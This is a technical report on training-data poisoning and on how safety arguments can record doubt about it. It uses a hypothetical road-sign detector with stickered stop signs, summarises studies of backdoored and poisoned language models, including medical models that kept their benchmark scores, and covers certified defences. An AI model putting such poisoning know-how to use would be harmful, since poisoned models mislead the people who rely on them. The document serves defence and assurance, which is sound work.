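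There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the figure of 250. Souly and colleagues tested narrow behaviours that are easy to measure, and they say more complex ones might need more data. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The pretraining attacks did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though the researchers consider the wider evidence on this inconclusive. Their results also don't show that 250 images is the right figure for a road-sign detector, which learns from labelled pictures and is much smaller. They note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than the poisoning of public web pages.

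### Medical models that kept their scores

In a *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, by replacing some of its medical content with false information. AHRQ, the US health research agency, summarises the paper in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

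According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose three medical topics with over 14 million references in The Pile and had an older language model write misinformation about them. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic with it. The resulting models gave more false answers on that topic and more harmful answers on medical subjects they had left alone. The researchers then lowered the amount to find where the harm would stop. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information.

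The 7% figure should be compared with the error rate of an unpoisoned model, since ordinary language models also make medical mistakes. NYU Langone, the New York hospital group whose researchers led the study, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm at that level as significant. It also reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned ones, so a hospital that chose the model by its benchmark scores would have had no warning. This is a more difficult case for quality checks than the gibberish backdoor, because the harm needed no trigger and the standard tests still missed it, even though a tester could have seen it in ordinary use.

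The team then built a check for the harm itself, comparing a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the malicious content. This check tests the model's output, not the dataset. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the rate at which it flags correct statements.

### Quality filters measured on poisoned data

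Few researchers had tested quality checks directly on poisoned data before 2026. Several have now done so, mostly for the text used to train language models, which developers select by automatically filtering web pages for ones that look well written.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to measuring the likelihood ratio *L*. It compares how much of three published sets of poisoned text survives the filters with how much of their clean counterparts does. The sets are reviews with a backdoor for a text classifier, code for a code-completion model, and text for a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. In every comparison, the poisoned and clean survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and sometimes the poisoned rate was higher. If half of the clean documents survive, for example, a gap of up to 6.4 points means *L* is between about 0.87 and 1.13 for each document.

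The reviews contained a rare word as the trigger, and one filter did lower their survival rate, by 3.4 points. It was a perplexity filter, which removes text with improbable wording, but the published filtering pipelines don't include it.

The same study tested Poison Fountain, a source of text that people spread on the web to spoil AI training. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Dividing the two gives an *L* of about 3.8, so passing the classifier nearly quadruples the odds that a page came from Poison Fountain rather than the ordinary web. Raw web pages include a lot of junk, so the ratio would be lower against well-written pages. Still, a filter for fluent text would be expected to keep fluent text that is false.

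The other experiments point in a similar direction, with some variation:

- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and screens them with three anomaly detectors and a language model that judges quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many poisoned examples a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right, and it missed the majority. Nearly 2% of this dataset was poisoned, a far higher share than in the image example.
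- *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) is more favourable to quality checks. Selecting fine-tuning data by quality removed some openly harmful samples, though the results varied by method and dataset, and some harmful samples remained even with aggressive filtering. Some of the samples that scored high on quality also weakened the model's safety.

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a study with no attacker, helps to explain these results. It injects ordinary errors, such as typing mistakes and missing values, into tables and measures which quality metrics change. Most respond to only a few kinds of error. A metric for format consistency fell only when the researchers added typing mistakes, most completeness metrics fell only when values were missing, and a metric for record consistency never changed. Semantic accuracy,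 however, responded to most errors because it checks whether each value equals the true one. To use it on the sign detector, the developer needs a trustworthy source for what each sign really is, and a dishonest annotator corrupts that source.

All of these experiments used text or tables. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a labelled driving dataset that had already passed checks like DR1 to DR5, so the ratios for the detector are still calculated rather than measured.

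### Crude poisoning and bulk label flips

Quality checks can work well against an attacker who is greedy or careless. The table uses the earlier check, which allows 30 disagreements in a sample of 1,000, with 2% of labels wrong by accident. In this example, the attacker swaps labels on ordinary, clear photographs, so the second annotator disagrees with every swapped label.

| Labels swapped, out of 1,000,000 | Chance that the dataset passes | *L* for a pass | Probability of poisoning after a pass, starting from 1% |
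|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.5% | 0.998 | 0.998% |
| 2,500 | 95% | 0.96 | 0.96% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001% |

A pass is strong evidence against an attack that swaps 20,000 labels and cuts the probability of one by a factor of about 17. A developer can cite the relabelling result to support a claim that nobody has degraded the detector by swapping labels in bulk, provided the claim gives the size of attack the check would have caught.

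This evidence is useful because indiscriminate attacks are a real possibility, and a detector that is bad at everything is dangerous. The check would also catch an annotator who labels at random to get paid faster, which is probably more common than a saboteur. But the evidence doesn't apply to the sticker photographs in the top row.

Visible triggers such as the yellow square are a middle case. If the inspector recognises every planted image, *L* falls from 0.975 to 0.78 for a sample of 1,000, and to about 0.05 for a sample of 12,000. Cinà and colleagues note that the same pattern in many images raises suspicion, but the inspector has to see the pattern at least twice, which is unlikely in a small sample. The chance that 1,000 random images contain two or more of the 250 planted images is about 2.6%. An inspector who sorted all the speed-limit images by appearance would do much better than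 one who looked at a random sample, without working more hours.

Automatic filters can also make poisoning harder without giving the developer much evidence against it. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text in a very large training corpus. To get enough poisoned text past it, the attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as without the filter but still only 0.00029% of the corpus. Realistic filters are less accurate and also discard a lot of harmless text, which makes the model worse.

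Correcting labels works similarly. If the developer of the sign detector finds and fixes 60% of all wrong labels in the full dataset, whatever their cause, the 250 planted ones might fall to about 100. In the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 was too few for the backdoor to work. The developer could thus defeat an attack without learning of it. But a reviewer could not tell from the quality report whether that had happened, because the report would look the same if the corrections had fixed only honest mistakes and missed every planted image.

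## How can a safety argument state doubt about its own evidence?

A developer may know that passing a label check provides almost no evidence about poisoning, but have no obvious place in the safety case to say so. GSN's assumptions are a poor fit because they record what the argument takes for granted, not known weaknesses in its evidence. Since about 2011, researchers have proposed several ways to record such weaknesses, but they disagree about which is best and whether to quantify the remaining doubt.

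### Two arguments instead of one

In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed dividing a safety case in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. They thought that mixing the two produces long, rambling arguments, because almost anything that might bear on safety can go in, and that this makes the weak points easy to overlook.

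The author ties the two arguments together at assurance claim points, which are small named black rectangles on the links of a GSN diagram. Each link asserts something that could be wrong:

- A link between a claim and its sub-claims asserts that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to support the claim.
- A link to a context or assumption element asserts that the information there is appropriate and trustworthy.
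- A link from a claim to evidence asserts that the evidence is enough to support the claim.

The AMLAS data argument contains all three kinds of link, and the sticker photographs cast doubt on each. Data that meets the four quality properties may still not be "sufficient". The data requirements cited as context may leave out poisoning. The label check may not support the accuracy claim if an employee has chosen which labels to falsify.

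At each claim point, the author gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies its assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence), and argues that the remaining deficits are acceptable. For evidence, the author makes this argument twice, once to show that the evidence is trustworthy and once to show that it is appropriate to the claim. Even if an inspector followed the relabelling procedure faithfully and recorded every result correctly, the results would still be the wrong sort of evidence for a claim about poisoning.

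Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as blind spots, because evidence that nobody has collected might turn out to be unfavourable. They list four ways to reduce a deficit. For the sign detector, these could be:

- changing the design, so that the car also checks a map for stop signs
- changing the operation, so that the car drives itself only on roads where that map is reliable
- changing the safety argument, by adding an independent source of evidence
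- collecting more evidence for the confidence argument, for instance by having a different contractor relabel a sample

The author of a safety argument cannot remove every deficit, so someone has to decide which ones to tolerate. Hawkins and colleagues recommend matching the effort spent on a deficit to its risk. To justify accepting one, the author argues either that unfavourable evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would hold up reasonably well if it did.

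Their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, includes a deficit about tampering, since a patient might alter the pump so that the design documents no longer describe it. They accept the deficit because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. The first two reasons would be poor ones for the sign detector, because a contractor's employee who plants photographs tries not to be noticed, and one would expect no reports whether or not the data were poisoned. The third could work, but only if the car has some check that doesn't depend on the poisoned detector.

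Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. Using one contractor to label both the training and the verification images would create a shared deficit.

*Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* reports that the FDA recommends a separate confidence argument, but the paper explores ways to combine it with the safety argument. Separation keeps the safety argument short, but a busy reviewer may never open the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues claim that separation makes arguments clearer, though they support this only with "preliminary experience". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (2024) still uses assurance claim points to connect a confidence argument to an argument about risk. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on a "risk-confidence-conformance approach", which adds conformance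 to risk and confidence. Results such as DR1 to DR5 would count as conformance under this approach, so readers would be less likely to mistake them for evidence about risk.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

A deficit is a statement of missing knowledge, such as "We have not looked for repeated patterns in the speed-limit images." A defeater is more specific because it gives a reason why part of the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues' safety-argument templates adopt the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows, even though it might still be true.

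John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein brought defeaters into assurance cases at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their reports from 2012 onwards include *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. The SEI's version has a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example with the sticker photographs |
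|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An engineer finds several stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", so the claim that nobody has planted data is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | The employee who planted the photographs also did the second labelling, so the reported agreement rate is unreliable |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The agreement rate is correct, but a sample of 1,000 images would usually contain none of the planted ones |

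The distinction affects what the developer does next. More relabelling by the same person cannot resolve the undermining defeater, and relabelling by an honest person does not resolve the undercutting one unless the sample is far larger.

The group at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) developed a method called eliminative argumentation, which is based on defeaters, or reasons for doubt. The writer of a safety argument lists the reasons why a claim could be false, looks for evidence that eliminates each one, and then looks for reasons to doubt that evidence and the inference from it. Goodenough's slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) define confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as the writer eliminates doubts. The SEI's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same approach to mathematical proofs, which engineers might expect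 to be beyond doubt.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-related equipment, used the technique in its 2018 certification. It had already obtained certificates using professionally prepared GSN diagrams and Bayesian networks. Its engineers wrote that the new technique let them doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and that it appears to make an assurance case "more honest". They conceded that it may not help a company that wants to push an inadequate product through certification. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a commercial supplier was willing to use the technique.

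*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as a "contrary approach" that some people favour. The other approach is to argue positively for the claim and use defeaters to test the argument. Neither method deals with a doubt that nobody thought of, so the choice between them matters less for poisoning than one might expect. A team that has never heard of clean-label attacks could eliminate every doubt on its list and still miss them.

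### Assurance 2.0

The positive approach, Assurance 2.0, comes from Robin Bloomfield, who also led the work on the templates, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI. They say a finished argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. Every defeater must either have an answer or remain as a residual doubt whose risk is negligible.

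This standard is hard to meet for a claim that nobody has poisoned the training data, because a single mislabelled stop sign with a sticker on it would be credible new information. The developer would have to investigate until such a discovery was no longer a realistic possibility, or show that the car would be safe anyway, and quality checks do neither.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the use of evidence into two steps. The first leads to a "measured" claim, which states what the evidence is. For the detector, this could be that a second annotator disagreed with 22 of 1,000 labels. The second leads to a "useful" claim, which states what the evidence means, such as that the labels are accurate enough for training. The author has to justify the second step and record any conditions in a side claim. This helps to expose the confusion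 between data quality and the absence of poisoning, because an author who wanted to get from 22 disagreements to "nobody has poisoned the data" would have to justify that step too, and would probably notice that there is no justification.

To test whether evidence can tell a true claim from a false one, Bloomfield and Rushby use a confirmation measure from the statistician I. J. Good. For evidence *E* and claim *C*, it is

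log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

If *C* is "the data are clean" and *E* is "the check passed", this measure is the logarithm of 1/*L*, where *L* is the likelihood ratio used earlier. A check that passes clean and poisoned data equally often scores 0. With natural logarithms, the inspection of 1,000 images, with an *L* of 0.975, scores about 0.025, and the check against 20,000 swapped labels, with an *L* of 0.06, scores about 2.8.

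Bloomfield and Rushby give a software-testing example with invented numbers, in which a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time. The measure is about 1.1 for these tests, which they call "rather poor evidential weight". For the image inspection, it is less than a fortieth of that.

After judging the evidence this way, they express confidence as the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. That probability can be high even if the evidence is weak. In the testing example it is 99.49%, but it was already about 98.5% before anyone ran a test. Likewise, the image inspection raises a reviewer's belief that the training data are clean only from 99% to about 99.02%. If the safety case reports "99% confidence that the data are clean, based on label inspection", almost all of that 99% comes from the reviewer's starting belief.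 Readers can see this only if they also have the confirmation measure or the starting probability.

### How serious is a residual doubt?

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, combining how likely the doubt is to matter with the worst thing that could happen if it does:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the acceptable threshold on its own. It cannot stay as a residual doubt, so the author must treat it as a defeater and eliminate or mitigate it.
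- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. Ten warnings that a person has reviewed by hand might be acceptable, but not a hundred.
- A manageable group consists of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay under the threshold.
- A negligible doubt stays below the threshold even when there are many like it.

The only doubts that may remain in the finished argument are negligible ones and a manageable number of minor ones. Counting doubts works for warnings from a software tool, but less well for poisoning, because one malicious employee could be the only instance and could be enough to poison the data. Without reliable figures for the likelihood of an attack, doubt about the sticker photographs is hard to class as negligible unless something else in the car limits the harm. An author who writes "We consider an attack unlikely" is making a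 judgement about the contractor's staff and should give reasons for it.

### Drawing the challenge

Version 3 of the GSN standard, from 2021, has a dialectic extension for showing doubts in the diagram. The author writes the challenge as a goal, supports it with any available evidence, and draws a dashed arrow from it to whatever it disputes. The target can be a goal, a piece of evidence or a link between them, so the diagram can show all three kinds of defeater. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks its target as defeated.

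An author could add the goal "Images with correct labels can still be poisoned" to the AMLAS data pattern and draw an arrow from it to the link between "the data are sufficient" and its four supporting claims. The arrow would show that the author accepts the four claims but disputes that they show the data are sufficient. Someone who read only the top of the diagram would see the dispute.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an assurance case becomes unwieldy and hard to read when it describes doubts in detail. It proposes keeping most of that detail on a separate card.

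### A taxonomy and a card

The same group had already tried to work out what kinds of doubt people raise. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), they searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained both a safety argument and defeaters. Many papers had partial safety arguments but no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own arguments for small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the team then merged the labels into seven categories:

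| Category | Example from the drone arguments |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | A model's training data left out wind patterns around tall buildings |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
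| Adversarial | Somebody jams the communications on purpose |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

Gohar and colleagues also separate accidental from deliberate problems. A gap in the training data comes under evidence validity, while a planted image would come under the adversarial category, which has only one subtype, "malicious intent". They leave detailed types of attack to specialised taxonomies, but warn that a claim such as "system configurations have been verified for correct operation" may not account for deliberate sabotage. Quality checks have a similar problem.

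A team can use the categories as a checklist, which will at least lead it to consider attackers. The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap, and six arguments is a small basis for a general list of what goes wrong. They applied the taxonomy to a new drone argument of their own but left tests with other users for later.

For the cards, Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The card has a line for its identifier, type, version, date and status (open, mitigated or residual, for example), followed by six questions. This is how a developer might fill one in for a single poisoning defeater:

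| Field | What it records | Possible entry for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The part of the argument in doubt, the doubt itself and where it came from | The accuracy claim; planted images can carry correct labels; published research |
| Why? | The rationale, underlying assumptions and severity | The label check compares labels with images, so it can't find these; a missed stop sign could kill |
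| Who? | The expertise of the people, and any tools, that raised or reviewed it | A safety engineer and a specialist in attacks on machine learning |
| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of life | Every time the team adds data from outside |
| Where? | The component and operating conditions | The detector; any junction where an attacker can place a trigger |
| How? | Monitoring, mitigation, its limits and the remaining risk | A map check; roads missing from the map remain exposed |

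The "When?" field may be the most useful for driving data, since each round of new images can bring the doubt back. The "Who?" field would show whether only people with data-quality expertise had considered the question.

There is little evidence that the cards work. Gohar and colleagues have filled them in for two systems, a drone's collision-avoidance system and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more as examples, but they have not yet run a user study. A completed card can also be unclear. Their drone card lists the problem in two of eight test flights in one field and in 15% of 100 missions in another, with no explanation of how the figures relate.

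### Should anyone calculate the confidence?

Hawkins and colleagues left quantifying confidence to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility". Patrick Graydon, one of those colleagues, later examined such attempts with Michael Holloway at NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) identified twelve proposed techniques in fifteen papers. Most came with an example that gave a plausible answer. They reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs and looked for answers that made no sense. They report counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques.

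One counterexample has 20 sub-claims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Several techniques still give high confidence in the claim that the sub-claims support. In another, two sub-claims have confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

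Averaging confidence across claims would be a bad way to treat poisoning, because many strong quality claims can hide one weak claim about poisoning. Suppose an author assigns 95% confidence to each of the four quality claims in the AMLAS pattern and 10% to a fifth claim, that nobody has planted data. The average is 78%. If the author replaces the four quality claims with DR1 to DR5, also at 95% each, the average rises to about 81%, although confidence in the claim about planted data is still 10%.

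In another example, the top claim depends on a list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these cases would never reach the calculation stage in Assurance 2.0. Assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and a sub-claim with very low confidence fails that check. They consider the averaging example contrived, because ten smaller tests would each deserve less confidence than one large one. Their own method multiplies the result by the confidence in the hazard list, so low confidence in the list lowers the overall figure.

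Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to Graydon and Holloway works if the argument includes the weak claim. If an argument makes four strong claims about data quality and none about poisoning, assessors have no weak claim to reject unless they ask whether the four are enough. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby answer mainly with reasoning and worked examples.

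The formula used to combine confidence in separate claims can also change the result a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, in seven ways. The results range from 55%, if the doubts add up, to 99.7%, if each claim independently supports the same conclusion. They give rules for choosing a formula, and now recommend the two they used to favour only in special cases. But an author who wanted a high figure could still describe the data-quality checks as independent support for one conclusion.

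They argue for using numbers because words are vague too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. They also cite the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that were too low, despite the engineers' concerns. They conclude that numbers can help to compare arguments and find weak spots, but only after people have examined the reasoning.

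*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a third party may not be able to reproduce subjective probabilities chosen by a developer's experts. It proposes a variation of the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert judgement, with language models as the experts. That might make the numbers easier to reproduce, but several models could make the same mistake.

For poisoning, a sensible compromise is to calculate the likelihood ratio for a named attack, where the assumptions are visible, without combining it into a single confidence figure for the whole safety case.

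### When a list of doubts creates false confidence

Writing down defeaters can also mislead, because a reviewer who sees forty defeaters, each with an answer, may conclude that the team has been thorough. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for cases where a team leaves out or misclassifies defeaters, or selects the ones it can answer, to make the argument look robust. The list can also be skewed without any dishonesty, since engineers who know a lot about fog will naturally produce many defeaters about fog.

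Gohar and colleagues hope that a card makes this harder, because the team has to record how severe each doubt is and why the team raised or dismissed it. They admit that the risk remains, and suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. Past failures would help little with poisoning, because a successful backdoor may never have caused one. An outside assessor who knows the attack literature would probably help more.

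Assurance 2.0 gives no credit for the number of defeaters, or doubts about the argument, that a safety case answers. One significant unanswered doubt is enough to stop the case, however many others it answers. This protects against padding a case with easily answered doubts, but not against leaving out a significant one.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, doubts that notation is the main problem. He expects more from a process in which the team looks for ways the system might be unsafe, instead of assembling a favourable case after the design is finished. A team that works this way could record the possibility of poisoning adequately in plain sentences, and using a diagram wouldn't prevent other teams from leaving it out. Still, if a safety case has a fixed place for doubts, a reviewer can point out when it is empty.

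### Assumption, deficit or defeater?

The easiest way for an author to mention poisoning in a safety case is to add a one-line assumption, such as "nobody has poisoned the training data". Bloomfield and colleagues treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption.

But Hawkins and colleagues treat the link to an assumption as an assertion that needs its own confidence argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to estimate how probable each assumption is. Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing example starts from the assumption that the test oracle is correct. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and for the sign detector it would be the labels on the verification images. Because low confidence in this assumption lowers confidence in the whole argument, they replace it with a supported claim that rests partly on reviews of the oracle.

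None of these researchers gives a single rule for choosing, but their definitions suggest one. The choice depends on what the author knows.

| What the author knows | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The argument relies on a statement that somebody else is responsible for, and there is no specific reason to doubt it | Assumption, with the responsible person's name | The security team controls who can change labels after delivery |
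| Evidence that bears on the claim is missing | Assurance deficit | Nobody has compared how different contractors label the same signs |
| There is a specific way in which the claim, the evidence or the inference could be wrong | Defeater | Planted images with correct labels would pass the label check |
| The team has investigated, some doubt remains, and a named person accepts it | Residual doubt | A search for repeated patterns found nothing, but a trigger that differs in every image would escape it |

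By this rule, "nobody has poisoned the training data" is a poor assumption, because the author can usually name several ways it could be false and a relevant check that nobody has done. Writing it as an assumption is still better than leaving it out, because a reviewer can then challenge it. But calling it an assumption makes it look settled, and in GSN it applies to the whole argument beneath it, including the claims about test results.

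An entry can change as the team learns more. If an auditor finds that former employees of the contractor can still log in, the team has a specific reason to doubt its assumption about access, and the entry becomes a defeater. If the entry is a deficit because the team hasn't compared the contractors' labels, comparing them closes it. But the team may then find that one contractor labels a suspicious number of stop signs as speed-limit signs. That would be evidence for a rebutting defeater, and the developer would have to investigate before relying on the data argument again.

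## What evidence does bear on poisoning?

The checks behind DR1 to DR5 supply almost no evidence against a defeater about planted images, so the defeater stays open until the developer finds better evidence. That evidence can come from how people handled the data, how the developer trains the model, or tests on the finished detector, but each piece supports a narrower claim than "nobody has poisoned the data".

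### Provenance and custody

The simplest provenance evidence is a source list, which records where each image came from and who labelled it. If the list is complete and nobody has forged an entry, it supports the claim that every image has a known origin, but it doesn't show that the sources were honest.

Access control records show who could have changed the data afterwards. Cinà and colleagues recommend that only authorised and trusted users should be able to modify or validate training data. A developer might use these records to claim that only fourteen named people could have altered a label. The contractor's employee may well be one of the fourteen, but the claim is still useful because a reviewer then knows whose honesty the argument depends on. Change logs add who edited which file and when. Cinà and colleagues value them mainly for identifying a malicious user after an attack, so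 a log that nobody has searched is weak evidence that no attack took place.

These records mostly lower a reviewer's prior odds of poisoning, because fewer people could have planted any. They don't provide a test that poisoned data would be likely to fail.

Hashes and signatures can reveal changes made to the data between signing and training. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A developer can hash every image and label, list the hashes in one file, and have a named person sign that file with a secret key. Without the signature, an attacker who can change the images can probably replace the hashes too. If the hashes still match on the day of training, the developer can claim that the data have not changed since signing, assuming that the key stayed secret and that the training run used the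 signed snapshot.

A matching hash does not show that the data were clean when they were signed, so the time of signing matters a lot. If a developer signs only the finished dataset, the signature protects it for perhaps a few days and does not reveal any changes other people made in the months before.

If the developer's own cars took the pictures, the developer can hash each image before sending it to the labelling contractor and reject any returned image whose hash is not on the list. This stops the employee from adding photographs. The employee could still mislabel genuine photographs, but would need a trigger that already appears in them, such as graffiti. The contractor has to return the labels in a separate file, because cropping or compressing an image changes its hash. This precaution takes very little effort and prevents the attack in the running example.

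### Quality evidence that counts

Some data-quality requirements already produce part of this evidence. ISO/IEC 5259-2 and ISO/PAS 8800 list traceability, the *Data Safety Guidance* calls for an audit trail, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for recording provenance. A developer who has met these requirements properly has most of a source list and a change log. A safety case can cite these records as evidence of where the images came from and how they were handled, but not as evidence that the images are harmless.

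*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, goes further and states that techniques for assessing data quality "are applicable to security assurance too". This is true for the adversary it mentions, who wants to disrupt or degrade a model, but not for one who plants a few stickered signs in the training data. Like prEN 18282, the report defines integrity by accuracy and completeness, so a reader could take its advice on preserving integrity as a request for more quality checks.

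In 2021 ETSI found no legal, policy or standards framework that specifically covered the security of AI data supply chains. It expected ordinary cybersecurity practice to deal with many of the threats, but warned that false or mislabelled data can be extremely hard to detect in a complex supply chain.

### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

Even good custody records depend on trusting people. Certified training instead limits how much damage a given number of planted images can do, whoever planted them. The best-known method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and works as follows:

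1. The developer chooses a number of partitions, *k*, and a rule that assigns each image to one of them using only the image's own content. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*. Adding or removing other images can't move an image to a different partition.
2. The developer trains *k* separate models, one on each partition. Training has to be repeatable, so the developer sorts the images first and fixes the random seeds.
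3. When the car sees a sign, all *k* models vote and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

An inserted image lands in one partition, so it can change one model and one vote. Levine and Feizi assume the worst, which is that a single planted image controls its model completely and moves that vote from the winner to the runner-up. Each planted image then shrinks the winner's lead by two. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the number of inserted or deleted images is at most

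*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

With 1,000 partitions, the vote might be 700 for "stop" and 300 for "speed limit". After 199 planted images, the worst possible result is 501 to 499, and the detector still answers "stop". With 200, the vote could be tied, so the guarantee covers either 199 or 200 images, depending on how the class numbers break the tie. The 250 planted images in the example exceed this limit and could change the vote to 450 to 550. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two partitions, so if the employee relabels images instead of adding them, the limit is only 99 or 100.

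An attack can exceed the guarantee and still fail. If 250 images fall into partitions at random, they reach about 221 different partitions, of which about 155 would otherwise have voted "stop". Even if every planted image captured its model, "stop" would still win by about 545 votes to 455. An attacker who could steer images into chosen partitions would do better. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) makes steering harder by giving each pixel a random weight before adding them up.

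Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the guarantee doesn't require a clean starting point. If an ensemble trained on the existing data votes 700 to 300, it would have given the same answer if any 199 of the training images had been left out. The guarantee also applies to a stop sign with a sticker on it, since the ensemble votes on whatever picture the camera delivers. Wang and Feizi add the condition that the sticker alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

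The guarantee covers the stability of each individual answer, not its correctness. A badly trained ensemble can vote for a wrong answer by a wide margin. To claim that the detector is both right and protected on, say, 80% of stop signs, the developer needs a test set with trustworthy labels, so the employee must not have labelled the test set too.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on a German road-sign benchmark with 39,209 training images and 43 classes. With 50 partitions, the ensemble was 89.2% accurate, and at least half of the test images had a guarantee against 20 insertions or deletions. With 100 partitions, accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the corresponding guarantee fell to 4 insertions or deletions.

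The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of partitions, so tolerating 250 planted images requires at least 500 partitions. On the German benchmark, that would leave about 78 images per model, fewer than two per class. A developer with a million images is better off, because 1,000 partitions would each hold 1,000 images, slightly more than each model had in the 50-partition experiment. The comparison is loose because the benchmark tests only classification, while the detector also has to find small signs in a full video frame.

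A larger dataset doesn't help if the task is also harder. Wang and Feizi applied the method to 1.28 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model chose the right class 52.5% of the time. Three partitions reduced that to 35.9% and sixteen to 18.3%, and the guarantee covered at most eight poisoned images. By making each model smaller, they cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 with sixteen partitions. But classifying the 50,000 test images took roughly six to eight times as long, which would be a serious problem for image recognition in a moving car.

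A developer that trusts the images and doubts only the labels can get a guarantee with much less loss of accuracy. In a second version of Levine and Feizi's method, each model learns from all the images without labels, plus the labels in its own partition. On the road signs, 400 partitions gave 95.8% accuracy, and half the test images had a guarantee against 176 changed labels. This version suits a developer that hashes its images before sending them out, since the contractor can then tamper only with labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) refines the calculation by using information from inside the models, whereas Levine and Feizi use only the models' votes.

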